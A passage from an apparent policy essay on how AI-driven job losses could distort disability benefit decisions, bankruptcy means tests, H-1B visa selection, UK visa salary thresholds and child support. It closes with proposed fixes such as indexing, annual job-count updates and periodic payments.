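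Many unskilled seated jobs involve clerical work or phone calls, which AI can increasingly do. *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication* gives the example of telephone solicitors. The country has about 42,000 full-time jobs of this kind, half of them unskilled. If AI halved the number of unskilled jobs to about 10,000, officials might still cite them, because the agency has never defined how many jobs make a "significant number". An applicant would then be denied benefits because of jobs she has little chance of getting.

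The agency still starts from the 1966 count, but it has made some changes. In June 2024 it stopped citing 114 occupations that barely exist, such as reptile farmer, and began requiring extra evidence for 13 others, including nut sorter. Since January 2025 it has encouraged the experts who testify at hearings to use other sources, such as a newer federal survey of job requirements. Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025) reports that the agency dropped a planned overhaul that was expected to replace the old data, and the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the plan was missing from the agenda released in July 2026. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that in October the agency clarified how officials should decide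 whether a person's limitations rule out much of the seated work.

Newer data could also lead to more denials. The old dictionary classifies cashiers as people who stand, so an expert who follows it can't suggest that job for someone who must sit. In the new survey, 0.8 percent of cashiers do seated work, so an expert could cite about 8,000 such jobs.

The analyst faces a different problem because officials first check whether an applicant can still do her own recent work, without considering whether that work still exists in significant numbers. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in 2003, in the case of an elevator operator whose employer had eliminated her job. If the analyst became ill two years after AI replaced her, the agency could deny her claim because she was still able to write reports. Since 2024 officials have looked back only five years instead of 15, so her old job would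 stop counting against her sooner.

### Bankruptcy and the last six months

American bankruptcy courts use much more recent pay. Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code cancels most debts without a repayment plan, but people with incomes above their state's median have to pass a means test. The court averages their monthly income over the six calendar months before they file and multiplies the average by 12. If they would have at least $286 a month left after allowed expenses, the court presumes that they can repay some of their debt.

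If the analyst files two months after losing her job and has no other income, the average includes four months at $12,500. The court treats her as earning $100,000 a year, which is above the median for a single person in most states. If she waits another four months, none of her old salary counts. The error therefore delays her by a few months, which could matter a lot if a creditor is about to take her wages or savings.

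Chapter 13 bankruptcy lets people keep their homes while they repay part of their debts over three to five years, but only if they have regular income. In *Hamilton v. Lanning* (2010), the Supreme Court considered the case of a woman whose six-month average income included a one-time buyout from her former employer. It held that judges may account for income changes that are known or virtually certain. A layoff notice would probably qualify, but a forecast that AI will replace financial analysts would not.

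Creditors bear most of the error once a plan begins. Suppose the analyst, while still earning her old salary, agrees to pay $1,000 a month for five years. If AI replaces her after two years and the court cuts the payments to $200 a month, creditors get about $31,000 instead of $60,000.

### Salary as proof of scarce skill

Immigration authorities use high pay as evidence that an employer needs a scarce skill. The United States issues up to 85,000 new H-1B visas a year under its main cap, mostly for jobs that require a degree. It used to choose among applicants by random lottery, but since February 27, 2026, better-paid applicants have had better odds, according to the National Law Review's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026* (2026). Applicants get four entries in the lottery at the highest of four wage levels and one at the lowest, according to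 MU Visa Advisor's *DHS Issues Final Rule for Weighted Selection of the Highest Wages* (2026).

The wage levels compare people in the same occupation and area. If AI halved every analyst's pay, a senior analyst would still get four entries, while a nurse early in her career might get one. The new system therefore rewards seniority even in occupations where workers are no longer scarce. It also makes it harder for foreign graduates to start careers while employers are already hiring fewer juniors.

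Employers must pay H-1B workers at least the going rate, which is based on a federal wage survey that combines three years of data. Suppose the analyst has an H-1B visa and the survey-based minimum for her job is still $130,000 after the market rate has dropped to $60,000. Her employer can't legally cut her pay to $60,000, so it has a strong reason to dismiss her. She would then usually have 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

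For a skilled worker visa, Britain generally requires a salary of at least £41,700, or the going rate for the occupation if that is higher. If pay in an occupation falls below this fixed threshold, employers can no longer sponsor most people in it. The rule fits the aim of admitting people with scarce skills, but migrants who already live in Britain may be unable to renew their visas.

### What would reduce the errors?

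Yearly payments would reduce errors in injury awards more than better forecasts would. English courts can already order payments over time, and since 2008 they have been able to link payments for care to care workers' wages. They could also link payments for lost earnings to analysts' pay. But if AI left only a few very well-paid analysts, average pay could rise even though the injured woman would probably have lost her job. Linking payments to the later earnings of people who were analysts when she was injured, as shown in their tax records, would be more accurate. Yearly payments also require the insurer to stay solvent for decades, and neither side gets a final settlement.

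Child support is easier to adjust because courts could use employers' quarterly pay reports. Support orders could automatically follow a parent's actual pay after a layoff, while courts kept imputing income to parents who quit. The child would then bear any loss the government didn't cover. Germany already pays an advance to many children who live with one parent and get too little support from the other.

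For disability claims, the quickest improvement would be to update job counts every year. The job requirements survey runs on an eight-year cycle. The Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* justifies this with research that found updates every five to ten years were enough, but that research predates current AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes yearly job counts for broad occupations. Social Security could use them to stop citing disappearing jobs, as it did with the 114 occupations, without waiting for a new survey. Weaver (2025), in *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies*, wants Congress to ask the agency which occupations it cites when it denies claims. Congress could also keep the data update separate from stricter eligibility rules. The abandoned overhaul was expected to combine them, and an Urban Institute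 analysis described by AARP found that the overhaul could deny benefits to hundreds of thousands of people.

Indexing would help most with visas. If the lottery compared applicants' pay with the median for all workers, occupations whose pay fell would gradually lose places to others. Applying this only to new applicants would protect people who had already moved. Indexing would do little for bankruptcy, because the government already updates the state medians regularly. Letting courts use a person's current income as soon as she loses her job through no fault of her own would help more.
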